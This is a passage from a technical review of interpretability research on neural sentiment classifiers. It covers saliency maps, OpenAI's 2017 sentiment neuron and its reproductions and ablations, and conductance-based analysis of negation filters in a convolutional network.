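The saliency of a dimension is the absolute value of its entry in $w(e)$. It measures how quickly the class score changes when the dimension's value changes slightly. A saliency heatmap has a row for each word, with one cell for each of the 60 dimensions of the word's vector.

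The cells in the saliency maps correspond to dimensions of the input vectors, so the maps don't show which hidden units handle negation, although the same derivative can be computed for a hidden unit. Because the maps use absolute values, they also don't show whether a dimension raises or lowers the score.

Li and colleagues define saliency with the class score, but they describe the values plotted in their heatmaps as derivatives of the loss, the error that training minimises. With two classes, the usual loss derivative is equal in size to the derivative of the gap between the two class scores multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class. At $p = 0.99$ the multiplier is 0.01, and at $p = 0.6$ it is 0.4, so the same sensitivity looks 40 times weaker in the more confident network. This affects comparisons of overall strength between networks, but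 not which words stand out within a sentence.

In "I hate the movie", "hate" had high saliency in all three networks. It stood out more clearly in the LSTM than in the simple network, and the other words had almost no saliency in the bidirectional LSTM. When Li and colleagues added "that I saw last night", "hate" still stood out, but words unrelated to sentiment also had a lot of saliency in the simple network. Li and colleagues thought the LSTMs' gates probably helped filter out these words.

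They also computed saliency for a larger network, trained on 4 million English sentences to repeat its input. When this network was about to produce "hate", the input words around "hate" had high saliency. By the time it reached "boring", it depended more on "plot" and "is", which it had just produced, and less on the input.

The saliency method failed on "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The simple recurrent network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, but nearly all the saliency fell on the second clause. When Li and colleagues gave the network only "though the plot is interesting", it confidently labelled the clause positive, so "I hate the movie" must have decided the classification of the full sentence despite its low saliency.

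They attribute this to the derivative being only a rough guide when the network is highly non-linear. Saturation could cause this. Suppose that "hate" pushes the input of a tanh unit from 0 to −3. The unit's activation falls from 0 to −0.995, close to its minimum of −1, and the slope falls from 1 to about 0.01. A small change to "hate" would then barely affect the activation, even though removing the word would change it greatly. Integrated gradients, a later method that adds up the slope along a path from a blank input, is designed for this problem.

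The two LSTMs gave more plausible maps for the same sentence. The LSTM emphasised the first clause, and the bidirectional LSTM emphasised both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting". But given the failure on the simple network, a plausible map isn't enough to show that the method worked. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) raised the general problem, for image classifiers, that the quality of a heatmap is hard to measure. On three large image collections, sensitivity-based heatmaps explained the classifiers' decisions less well than those from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network.

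Li and colleagues also proposed a simpler measure, the squared difference between a word's value in each embedding dimension and the sentence average. Because it uses the word vectors before the network combines them, it can't show how "not" affects "good".

### Was negation localised in a few units?

The localist claim rests on a few phrases that Li and colleagues judged by eye. They didn't count the units that changed, check the same units on new phrases or switch any of them off. This approach was common at the time. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes researchers visualising salient features in selected examples.

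It's easy to find accidental patterns among 60 units. If each unit's sign were a coin toss for every phrase, a unit would have a one in eight chance of changing sign between the plain and negated phrases in all of three pairs, so we'd expect seven or eight such units out of 60. Real activations aren't coin tosses, but a few pairs can't establish much.

A proper test would use the paired sentences from the previous section, with "not" or "also" before many positive and negative adjectives. Let $\Delta_j$ be the average change in unit $j$ when "not" replaces "also". The share of the total change that falls on the top $k$ units is

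$$C_k = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \Delta_j^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{60} \Delta_j^2}$$

If negating an adjective changed all 60 units equally, the top three would account for 5% of the total change. Researchers would select the top units using half of the adjectives and calculate those units' share of the change on the other half. They would then do the same for ordinary substitutions, such as "still" for "also". If the changes from those substitutions were just as concentrated, the concentration would not be specific to negation, but would reflect a network with few active units in general.

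If researchers recorded activations at every word, the negation effect and its interaction with sentiment would separate units that mark "not" from units that follow the sentiment of the phrase. The same design with "incredibly" in place of "not" would test the intensity units.

Interventions would have taken little compute in networks this small. Researchers could have held each unit at its average value while the network processed "not good", and checked whether the output moved towards the output for "good". They could also have tested all 1,770 pairs of units. If a few units computed negation, holding them fixed should change the outputs for "not good" and "not bad" but leave those for "good" and "bad" mostly unchanged. Holding the same number of random units fixed should have a much smaller effect.

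A year later, two of the same researchers helped develop this kind of test. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the probability of the correct label changed. They criticised the earlier saliency method for assuming that the score is a linear combination of the inputs. They didn't look for negation units, but some of their results are relevant to the claim. In a network that labelled parts of speech, importance was more evenly spread in the higher layers, so the output depended less on any one unit. Dropout had a similar effect on the input dimensions. The 2015 classifiers also used dropout, which is a reason to expect less localisation in them, though the tasks and networks were different.

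The same study shows that a prominent dimension can mislead. With one set of pretrained word vectors, a single dimension dominated almost every task. It correlated with how common a word was. When the researchers removed it and retrained the network, another dimension became dominant. When they removed both and retrained again, performance didn't drop. A bar that changes at "not" might likewise reflect how common the word is, which is another reason to compare "not" with "also".

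In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) found LSTM cells whose roles are easier to check. Their networks read *War and Peace* or Linux source code one character at a time. One cell's value was high at the start of each line and decayed until the line ended. Another cell stayed on inside quotation marks, in one example for about 230 characters. These examples were also selected, but quotation marks and line breaks are visible in the text, so anyone could count how often such a cell fails to track them. A similar count for negation would first require someone to decide which words each "not" applies to.

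## The single sentiment unit in a review language model (2017)

Li and colleagues studied classifiers trained on sentiment labels. In 2017, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found a unit that tracks sentiment in a language model trained without labels, only to predict the next character of product reviews. OpenAI released the model's weights, which let other researchers confirm that the unit predicts sentiment well. They also found that the other 4,095 units together predict sentiment about as well.

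### Learning sentiment from next-byte prediction

The training text was 82 million Amazon reviews, or about 38 billion bytes. In ordinary English text, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark. After each byte, the network updates its state and outputs a probability for every possible next byte. One pass through the reviews took about a month on four graphics processors.

Tracking the reviewer's opinion should help with these predictions. If a review has reached "I would definitely", the next word is more likely to be "recommend" in a glowing review and "return" in an angry one. Radford and colleagues thought this probably explained why the network learned about sentiment, but they left open why it did so in such a precise form.

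The network is a multiplicative LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units. When it computes its gates and candidate values, it replaces the previous hidden state, $h_{t-1}$, with

$$m_t = (W_{mx} x_t) \odot (W_{mh} h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for the current byte, $W_{mx}$ and $W_{mh}$ are learned matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each byte rescales the information from the previous state differently, so the network effectively has a different update rule for each byte. In trial runs, it learned faster than an ordinary LSTM of the same size.

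The gates may help explain why so much sentiment information ended up in one unit. Each unit has its own forget gate, so it can hold its value over many bytes while other units change. A property spread over fifty units would need fifty gates to stay open together. Radford and colleagues suggested that gating might lead a network to store a property in one unit, but they didn't test this by training a network without gates.

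### From 4,096 weights to one unit

Radford and colleagues turned the language model into a classifier by running each text through it and fitting a logistic regression to the final cell values. On the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the classifier was 91.8% accurate, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, an ensemble of 30 models.

The classifier needed only 11 labelled sentences to match a convolutional network trained on 6,920, and 232 to match the ensemble, according to OpenAI's blog post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017). An L1 penalty worked better than L2 when labels were scarce, which suggested that most of the units were irrelevant. When Radford and colleagues inspected the weights, one unit stood out.

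"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" plots a histogram of the sentiment unit's final values on the IMDB film reviews. The histogram has two peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive, with a clear gap between them. Part of the gap probably comes from the dataset, which leaves out reviews with middling star ratings.

A single threshold on the unit classifies 92.30% of IMDB's 25,000 test reviews correctly. A classifier that uses all 4,096 units reaches 92.88%, or 145 more reviews. Radford and colleagues concluded that a single number holds almost all the information about sentiment that the model retains.

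A sentiment unit appeared in more than one training run. In a version of the paper they submitted to a 2018 conference, Radford and colleagues describe a second model that differed only in how they parameterised the weights. Its best unit, which they chose on separate validation data, was 92.42% accurate on IMDB.

Chada (2017), in the blog post *Sentiment Neuron*, tested the unit on Yelp reviews without using labels to set the threshold. Classifying a review as positive when the unit's value was above zero gave about 93.67% accuracy. A logistic regression on all the units, trained on the full Yelp set, reached about 94.86%.

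### Following the unit through a review

Because the network updates after every byte, the unit's value can be plotted letter by letter. Radford and colleagues did this for six reviews, drawn at random from 100 they had picked for high contrast. They described the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment. Words such as "best" and "horrendous" caused especially large changes.

Some of the largest changes in the unit's value came at the ends of sentences and phrases. In OpenAI's example, "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no sentiment. Chada saw the same pattern on Yelp, usually at the full stop.

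One possible explanation is that other units hold information about an unfinished sentence and pass it to the sentiment unit when the sentence ends. If so, those units might combine "not" with an adjective, and the sentiment unit would receive only the result. The traces can't confirm this, because they show one unit at a time.

The unit's running estimate of local sentiment can also be wrong about the review as a whole. In one of Chada's examples, a negative Yelp review ends by praising a different restaurant, and the unit's value rises. The value is also positive during some sarcasm at the start of the review. Radford and colleagues suspected that the model focuses on the last few sentences of a long text, though Chada found no relationship between a review's length and the unit's errors.

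### Holding the unit at −1 or +1

Radford and colleagues tested whether the unit affects the model's output. They fixed the unit's value at −1 or +1 at every step while the model generated reviews, and printed five random samples for each setting.

The sentiment of the samples generally matches the unit's setting. One sample generated with the unit at +1 begins "Best hammock ever!", and one generated at −1 includes "A waste of time and money". However, three of the five negative samples begin with praise, such as "Great little item" or "great product but no seller", while none of the positive samples contains an obvious complaint. Radford and colleagues thought the praise in the negative samples might reflect the training data, which has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Another possibility is that other units also carry sentiment and continued to make positive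 text more likely.

The experiment shows that the unit can steer the output, but not how much the model relies on the unit when nobody interferes. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) makes the same distinction between sensitivity and reliance for experiments that push a transformer's activations towards an emotion.

The clamped values are also extreme. Radford and colleagues plotted the unit's cell value in the histogram, but they say they clamped its hidden state. The hidden state reaches −1 or +1 only when the output gate is fully open and the tanh is saturated. Holding it there at every byte sends the rest of the network a stronger and steadier signal than it would normally receive. A fairer test would use values from real negative and positive reviews and clamp other units for comparison.

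Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, measured the effect on a much larger sample. They used a version of the model based on code from NVIDIA. For each of 1,000 real reviews from Amazon and 1,000 from Yelp, they generated 20 new reviews, with and without clamping the unit to the original's sentiment. A separate classifier, about 96% accurate on real reviews, then judged whether the new reviews kept that sentiment.

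On Amazon reviews, clamping the unit raised the share that kept the original sentiment from 63.2% to 70.7%. On Yelp reviews, the share was 71.0% without clamping and 70.1% with it, a difference well within the margin of error. Even with the unit clamped at its limit, about three in ten reviews had the wrong sentiment according to the classifier. Some of these may be classifier errors, since generated text is often stranger than the real reviews the classifier was trained on. Still, the unit gave much weaker control than the printed samples suggest.

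### Deleting the unit from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, used the released weights to test whether a classifier needs the sentiment unit. They trained one classifier on all the units, one on all except the sentiment unit, and one on the sentiment unit alone. Besides SST and IMDB, they used MR (short film reviews) and CR (customer reviews of products). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

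| Units in the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit made little difference on any dataset. Donnelly and Roegiest say that including it seems to hinder performance on SST, but the difference of 0.11 percentage points is about two sentences in a test set of roughly 1,800. They also deleted each unit in turn and retrained the classifier. The best result on SST was 92.15%, or about seven more sentences classified correctly than with all the units. A gain of that size could arise by chance in more than 4,000 attempts.

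Radford and colleagues showed that the sentiment unit alone is nearly enough to classify sentiment accurately, at least on IMDB, and Donnelly and Roegiest showed that it isn't necessary. These findings are compatible because other units can duplicate its information.

On IMDB, using the sentiment unit alone produced 11% more errors than using all the units. On SST, it produced 39% more. The other units seem to add more when a text gives less evidence of its sentiment. A long review usually expresses its opinion several times, while an SST sentence may express it only once and indirectly.

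However, Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the unit only from the classifier's inputs. The language model still ran with all 4,096 units, and at every byte, the sentiment unit's hidden state fed into the calculations for the other units. Some of their sentiment information may therefore have come from the sentiment unit.

To find out, researchers would have to hold the unit at its average value while the model processes each review, then train a classifier on the remaining units. They could also measure whether the model gets worse at predicting the next byte, especially in words such as "love" and "disappointed". Doing the same with random units would again provide a baseline. Neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest ran this test.

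Researchers have run similar tests on other networks. Xin, Lin and Yu (2019), in *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, found LSTM units that specialise in particular labels. Dropping these units significantly reduced accuracy on their labels, while dropping an arbitrary unit had little effect. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removed a sentiment direction, a weighted combination of many units, from three transformers as they ran. This made sentiment harder to read from their activations, while removing a random direction of matched size reduced accuracy by at most 0.88 percentage points.

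### One hundred random units

Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units. The sentiment unit's score of 88.52% fell in the lower tail of their scores. The sentiment unit's presence in some of the random sets can't explain this, because a set of 100 would include it only about 2.4% of the time.

This is strong evidence that other units carry sentiment information, but the comparison is between 100 units and one. A large group can do well even if each member is almost useless. Suppose that a unit's values follow two equally wide bell curves, one for each class, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. The best single threshold then has an accuracy of

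$$\Phi(d/2)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 88.52% corresponds to a $d$ of about 2.4. If 100 units have independent errors and each has a separation of $d_1$, the best weighted sum of them has a separation of $\sqrt{100}\,d_1 = 10\,d_1$. To match the sentiment unit, each would need a separation of only 0.24, which gives an accuracy of about 55% on its own.

The errors of real units overlap, so 100 units with an accuracy of 55% would probably do worse than this. Still, most of the random units needn't be sentiment units in any useful sense. When Donnelly and Roegiest trained a classifier on each unit separately, they found many poor predictors and a few that rivalled the sentiment unit. Those few challenge the idea of a single sentiment unit more than the random groups do.

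Chada may have found another sentiment unit. Unit 801 also had a fairly large weight in the Yelp classifier, and the model wrote "This is the greatest movie ever!" with the unit's value held at −1, though one sample is weak evidence that the unit affects sentiment. Chada saw no obvious pattern in the traces of the other highly weighted units.

### Adding "Wonderful" to the end

The final state comes after the last byte, so the end of a text may influence it too much. To test this, Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test example and kept the original labels. They compared final-state features with mean-pooled features, which average each unit's value over the whole text. For IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long as the others, they also added ten sentiment words in a separate test. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

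| Features and added word | SST | MR | CR | IMDB, one word | IMDB, ten words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state, nothing added | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 | 92.28 |
| Final state, "Wonderful" | 52.17 | 57.22 | 77.06 | 91.16 | 50.30 |
| Final state, "Terrible" | 72.16 | 59.52 | 48.01 | 90.69 | 53.17 |
| Mean-pooled, nothing added | 88.03 | 82.97 | 89.52 | 92.82 | 92.82 |
| Mean-pooled, "Wonderful" | 89.13 | 82.88 | 90.05 | 92.87 | 89.73 |
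| Mean-pooled, "Terrible" | 89.02 | 83.63 | 90.98 | 92.91 | 92.68 |

About half of the SST sentences are positive, so a classifier that labelled almost everything positive would score roughly 52.17%. One word at the end overrode the rest of the sentence. The mean-pooled features hardly changed, because a nine-letter word makes up only a small part of the average.

Without an added word, however, mean-pooling was nearly four percentage points less accurate on SST but slightly more accurate on IMDB. Combining both kinds of features gave the best IMDB result, 93.86%.

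The classifiers in this experiment used all 4,096 units, so the experiment tests the whole final state rather than the sentiment unit alone. The result is consistent with the sentiment unit estimating local sentiment, but other units may be equally sensitive to the last word. Donnelly and Roegiest could have tested the sentiment unit itself by checking how often the added word moved it across its threshold.

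The labels also become less reliable when the text changes. A reader who sees "Wonderful" after a complaint might take it as sarcasm or be unsure what the reviewer thinks. But a drop to near chance is much larger than this ambiguity would justify. It is also a reason for caution when comparing phrases such as "good" and "not good" by their final states, because both end in the same strongly positive word, which may hide the effect of "not".

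### Reproductions on more and less data

Puri, Kirby and colleagues at NVIDIA (2018) reproduced the experiment much faster in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, training the same kind of 4,096-unit network on the Amazon reviews in about four hours with 128 graphics processors. Their longer runs were 90.4% to 92.7% accurate on IMDB with all units, and a network with 8,192 units reached 93.8% on SST. They don't give accuracies for single units.

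Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own reproduction and again found one unit with a dominant weight. In both their model and NVIDIA's, high values of this unit indicated negative sentiment, the reverse of the original. The sign is arbitrary, because reversing a unit's values and adjusting the weights into and out of it to match leaves the network's predictions exactly the same. Anyone who clamps a unit in a new model therefore has to check first whether its high values indicate positive or negative sentiment.

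For the bachelor's thesis *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, Denk (2018) trained ordinary LSTMs on 0.2 million, 2 million and 20 million Amazon reviews. No sentiment unit emerged with 0.2 million reviews, but with 20 million, one unit stood out in the classifier's weights, even though the network had only 2,048 units. Denk's best classifier using all units was about 87% accurate on SST, compared with 91.8% for the original.

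Denk also looked for units that separate spam from ordinary email and happy from sad song lyrics. The results for spam were mixed. With a different implementation, all units together gave 91% accuracy and the best unit alone gave 87%. No mood unit emerged for the lyrics. The training set was small, at 57,650 songs, but tracking mood may also have helped the network less than tracking a reviewer's opinion.

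### Negated and intensified phrases

None of these researchers compared the unit's values on matched phrases such as "good", "not good" and "very good", and no such test of the original unit or its reproductions is known. High accuracy on whole reviews is a poor substitute for this test. On the Yelp reviews, Radford and colleagues report 93.66% for a classifier that counts words and ignores their order, practically the same as the sentiment unit's accuracy of about 93.67% in Chada's test. The word-counting classifier had the advantage of training on Yelp labels, but its score shows that a system can do this well without combining "not" with the word it negates.

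IMDB has a similar problem. A classifier that counts sequences of up to three words was 91.87% accurate, only 0.43 percentage points below the sentiment unit. Like a narrow convolutional filter, it misses any negation that spans more than three words.

The closest thing to a negation test is one of Chada's traces, in which the unit's value fell at "not a good" in a negative restaurant review. We'd expect this fall if the unit follows the sentiment of the phrase, but also if it goes down at "not" or at any phrase that is common in bad reviews. To tell these apart, we'd need to know whether the value rises at "not a bad".

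Chada also held the unit at its positive value and had the model continue from "I can't". One continuation began "I can't wait to try the other flavors", which is positive despite the negator, but "can't wait" is a fixed expression that the model could have learned as a whole. Another was "I can't believe I bought this book", which sounds more like a complaint.

There is even less evidence about intensity. The unit's large changes at "best" and "horrendous" are responses to strong words, so they don't show how it responds to intensifiers acting on other words. The classifier using all 4,096 units beat the previous best result on SST with two classes. With five classes, from very negative to very positive, it was 52.9% accurate, slightly below the previous best of 53.6%. Radford and colleagues called this confusing. It could mean that the model captures polarity better than strength, but they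 give no five-class result for the sentiment unit alone.

A proper test would be easy to run with the released weights. Researchers could give the model paired sentences with "not", "also" and "very". They could record the unit's activation both at the adjective and after the full stop, because much of the change comes at the end of a sentence.

Clamping the unit could show how the model uses it under negation. Researchers would hold the unit at +1 while the model processes "The film is not", compare the probabilities of "bad" and "good" as the next word, then repeat this at −1. If the unit sets the sentiment of the whole phrase, +1 should favour "bad", because "not bad" is more positive than "not good". If it only makes positive words more likely, +1 should favour "good".

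## Negation filters in a convolutional sentiment classifier (2018)

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, looked for negation units in a convolutional network that classifies reviews. They calculated how much each unit contributed to the network's output, using a measure they called conductance, rather than comparing activations. They concluded that the network "has dedicated filters for handling negations". Their examples support only the weaker claim that some filters respond to common negated phrases.

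### The 256 filters

The network is a variant of one that Kim (2014) introduced in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*. It represents each word by 50 numbers and has 64 filters for each window width from three to six words, or 256 in all. For a filter with weights $w$, bias $b$ and a width of $h$ words, the activation after max-pooling is $\hat c$:

$$c_i = \text{ReLU}(w \cdot x_{i:i+h-1} + b), \qquad \hat c = \max_i c_i$$

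Here $x_{i:i+h-1}$ is the list of word vectors in the window that starts at word $i$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The 256 maxima feed a layer of 10 neurons, which feeds the output. Kim's best version was 88.1% accurate on the two-class treebank. Dhamdhere and colleagues give no accuracy for their version, so we don't know how well it classified negated sentences.

Because of the ReLU, a filter's activation is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the filter raises or lowers the positive score. That depends on the weights that come after it. For example, a filter that matches "terrible" might have an activation of 3 and a weight of −1 towards the positive score, while one that matches "wonderful" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1. Both activations are positive, but the first filter lowers the score by 3 and the second raises it by 2.

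Filters often had opposing effects in the real network. For each of 100 sentences, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed the filters one at a time, then divided the absolute value of the summed effects by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 if all the effects have the same sign, and 0.2 in the example above. It was far below 1 for most sentences.

### Integrated gradients and conductance

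Multiplying a unit's activation by the slope of the output gives the effect a sign. But the slope can be near zero where the output has levelled off, which is also a weakness of first-derivative saliency. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed this with integrated gradients. They choose a baseline input $x'$, such as a vector of zeros for every word, and move in a straight line from it to the real input $x$, adding up the slopes on the way. The contribution of input number $i$ to the output $F$ is

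$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The contributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property known as completeness. If the score is 0.1 for the baseline and 0.9 for the sentence, they sum to 0.8.

Conductance is the part of this contribution that passes through a hidden unit $y$. Dhamdhere and colleagues obtain it with the chain rule:

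$$\text{Cond}^y_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Both slopes are those at the point on the path that $\alpha$ marks. Summing over all the inputs gives the unit's total conductance. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the total simplifies to

$$\text{Cond}^y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

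At each small step from the baseline to the sentence, we multiply the change in the unit's activation by the output's slope with respect to that unit, then add up the results. Completeness holds here too, so the total conductances of all the units in a layer sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. The longer formula is still useful because it shows which words a filter's contribution came from.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients to internal units, although recent benchmarks use slightly different variants.

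### Correcting the saturation example

Dhamdhere and colleagues use a small network with $y = 2x$ and $z = \max(y, 1)$ to show why the whole path matters. The baseline is $x = 0$ and the input is $x = 1$. They state that $z$ has saturated at 1, so its slope with respect to $y$ is 0.

This is wrong for the function as printed. At $x = 1$, $y$ is 2, so $z$ is also 2 and the slope is 1. The function is flat near the baseline, not near the input. They probably meant $z = \min(y, 1)$, which fits their description.

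| Function | $z$ at baseline | $z$ at input | Slope at input | Gradient × activation | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(y, 1)$, as printed | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $\min(y, 1)$, corrected | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the corrected version, $z$ rises with $y$ until $x = 0.5$ and then stays flat. The conductance of $y$ is therefore

$$\int_0^{0.5} 1 \cdot 2\,d\alpha + \int_{0.5}^1 0 \cdot 2\,d\alpha = 1$$

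This matches the change in $z$, whereas gradient × activation assigns zero attribution to $y$. Their argument still holds after the correction, but the error also appears in the conference version (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2019).

Another of their examples needs a similar correction. A unit $y = x$ feeds $\max(y-1, 0)$, and the input is slightly below 1. They say that gradient × activation gives the unit a score of nearly 1 although the output is 0, but the slope there is 0, so the score is also 0. Their point does hold for an input of 1.1, where the output is 0.1, gradient × activation gives 1.1, and conductance gives 0.1.

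### Comparing the measures with ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 random sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each sentence, they removed one filter at a time, recorded the change in the score, and correlated these changes with four measures of the filters' importance.

| Measure | Mean correlation with ablation |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.99 |
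| Conductance | 0.88 |
| Activation | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | −0.43 |

Internal influence comes from *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018). In the form tested here, it averages the output's slope with respect to the unit along the path but ignores how much the unit changes. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute its negative correlation to the missing terms, including the word vector, whose values are mostly negative. This may not be the full explanation, because activations are never negative, and removing a filter should therefore usually change the score in the direction given by its slope. We'd expect internal influence to agree with ablation at least in sign.

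They discount the 0.99 for gradient × activation because removing filters one at a time measures nearly the same thing. If the layers above a filter are close to linear, setting its activation $a$ to zero changes the output by about $a$ times the gradient, which is what gradient × activation computes. Only two small layers follow the filters in this network, so the approximation works well.

But if the aim is to predict the effect of removing one filter, this is a reason to use gradient × activation. Conductance instead divides the output among units that all changed together. The two measures can differ when units duplicate each other. For example, if the output is $\min(a + b, 1)$ and both units go from 0 to 1, removing either one alone has no effect. Gradient × activation is 0 for both units, while conductance is 0.5 for each.

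Even when many units are removed at once, conductance may not predict the effect better than the slope multiplied by each unit's change from baseline. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues reset the 10% of neurons that had moved furthest from their baseline values. In the first convolutional layer, the average error in predicting the change in output was 457.9 for conductance and 457.3 for the slope method. The researchers warned against generalising from this result, because the slope method fails under saturation.

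The 2019 version drops the ablation comparison and tests whether the top-ranked filters are good inputs for a new classifier. In classifying questions by type, the five best filters by conductance gave 86.58% accuracy, compared with 54.17% for the five best by activation. With 20 filters, the accuracies were 93.64% and 92.09%, a difference of about nine of the 566 test questions.

### Most filters push towards one polarity

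Dhamdhere and colleagues also plotted the sign of every filter's conductance on about 4,000 treebank sentences, treating values very close to zero as neutral. Very few filters had positive conductance on some sentences and negative conductance on others.

The architecture makes this likely. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, studied similar networks without the layer of 10 neurons. In those networks, each filter has a fixed weight for each class and its activation can't be negative, so it can only favour one class over the other. The extra layer in Dhamdhere and colleagues' network could reverse a filter's effect from one sentence to another, but it seems to have done so rarely.

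If each filter can only be evidence for one sentiment, "not good" and "not bad" need different filters, because "not good" suggests a negative review and "not bad" a positive one. The 2019 version confirms that the two sets of filters differ.

### Choosing filters for "not good" and "not bad"

To find negation filters, Dhamdhere and colleagues ran "this is not good" through the network and looked for filters with high conductance that came mainly from the words "not good". Three filters qualified. To check that these filters didn't serve another purpose in other text, they ran about 4,000 treebank sentences through the network and noted which ones produced high conductance in any of the three. They then repeated the procedure for "not bad".

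The results for "not good" are mixed. Only three of the eight printed sentences contain "not", and one of those calls a film "nothing if not sincere", which means very sincere. Others contain words that weaken a claim, such as "barely" and "mildly". Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the filters also capture "diminishing" and make some stray errors.

The "not bad" filters look more specific. Nine of the ten printed sentences contain a negator or a phrase with "no", including "never boring", "never lethargic" and "not too pretentious". The filters were chosen using only "not bad", so they must have learned something more general than that phrase.

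Some of this generality may come from the word vectors. When Kim let a network adjust its word vectors during training on the treebank, the nearest neighbours of "n't" became "not", "never", "nothing" and "neither". Before training, they had included "os" and "ireland". After training, a filter that matches "not" would also match the other negators.

### Two ways for a filter to handle "not"

A network can also respond to negation without negation filters. A filter's score before the ReLU is the sum of one term per word, plus any bias. Jacovi and colleagues give these terms for a positive filter in a network trained on electronics reviews.

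| Phrase | First word | Second word | Third word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is surprisingly good | 2.30 | 4.32 | 2.80 | 9.42 |
| is extremely useful | 2.30 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 9.50 |
| is not useful | 2.30 | −3.40 | 3.96 | 2.86 |
| is not good | 2.30 | −3.40 | 2.80 | 1.70 |
| not very satisfied | −2.60 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 4.66 |

The filter adds a fixed amount for each word in each position, whatever the other words are. "Extremely" raises the score, and "not" lowers it enough to keep the phrase below the level at which the filter affects the decision. So an ordinary positive filter gives the network no positive evidence for "not good".

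This can't turn "not bad" into positive evidence. A filter can do that only if it responds to the combination of words, which the ReLU makes possible. For example, a filter could add 2 for "not" and 2 for "bad", subtract 2 for "good", and have a bias of −3. Its activation would be 1 for "not bad" and 0 for "not good", "bad" alone or "not" alone. It would be fair to call this a negation filter, and the "not bad" filters might work this way.

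A filter can appear to handle negation when it has only learned a common phrase. Jacovi and colleagues found a positive filter in a Yelp classifier that responds to "go wrong", because reviewers nearly always write "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong". The filter's three-word window doesn't include the negator in examples such as "go wrong when". "Go wrong" phrases made up 17% of its high-scoring matches. The other 83% were mostly phrases with an intensifier before a positive word, such as "am so grateful", so the filter responded to more than one pattern.

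### Are the filters dedicated to negation?

Dhamdhere and colleagues don't report how many of the filters' high-conductance sentences contain a negator, or how many negated sentences the filters miss. We'd need both numbers to call the filters dedicated to negation. They also didn't measure accuracy on negated sentences after removing the chosen filters together. The ablation correlations can't replace this test, because they cover all the filters on random sentences.

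If the three filters are dedicated to negation, removing them should mainly affect negated sentences, as with the 2015 classifiers. Here, the baseline should be removing random filters with similar total conductance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures both the necessity and the specificity of groups of neurons in language models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces each neuron's activation with its value on an alternative input, because zeroing can push a network into states it would not normally reach. Researchers could do the same in the sentiment classifier by running it on "this is not good" while holding the three filters at their values for "this is also good".

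A small effect from removing negation filters would be hard to interpret. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that a relatively large number of filters influence each prediction, so other filters might compensate for the missing ones. Researchers would need to remove progressively larger groups of filters to test this.

A theoretical result also supports testing the network directly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that complete and linear methods such as integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring some aspects of a model's behaviour. They found that running the model repeatedly on inputs suited to the question can work better. Their theorems concern input features, but conductance is also complete and linear.

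Conductance could still help if researchers changed the baseline. With a blank baseline, a filter's conductance on "this is not good" mixes the effect of "not" with the effects of the other words. If the baseline were "this is also good" instead, the conductances of the 256 filters would add up to the change in score when "not" replaces "also". Researchers could then calculate how much of that change passes through the three filters, and test whether the same filters matter for "not enjoyable" or "never funny".

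## Negation and intensity across many units of a recurrent network (2020)

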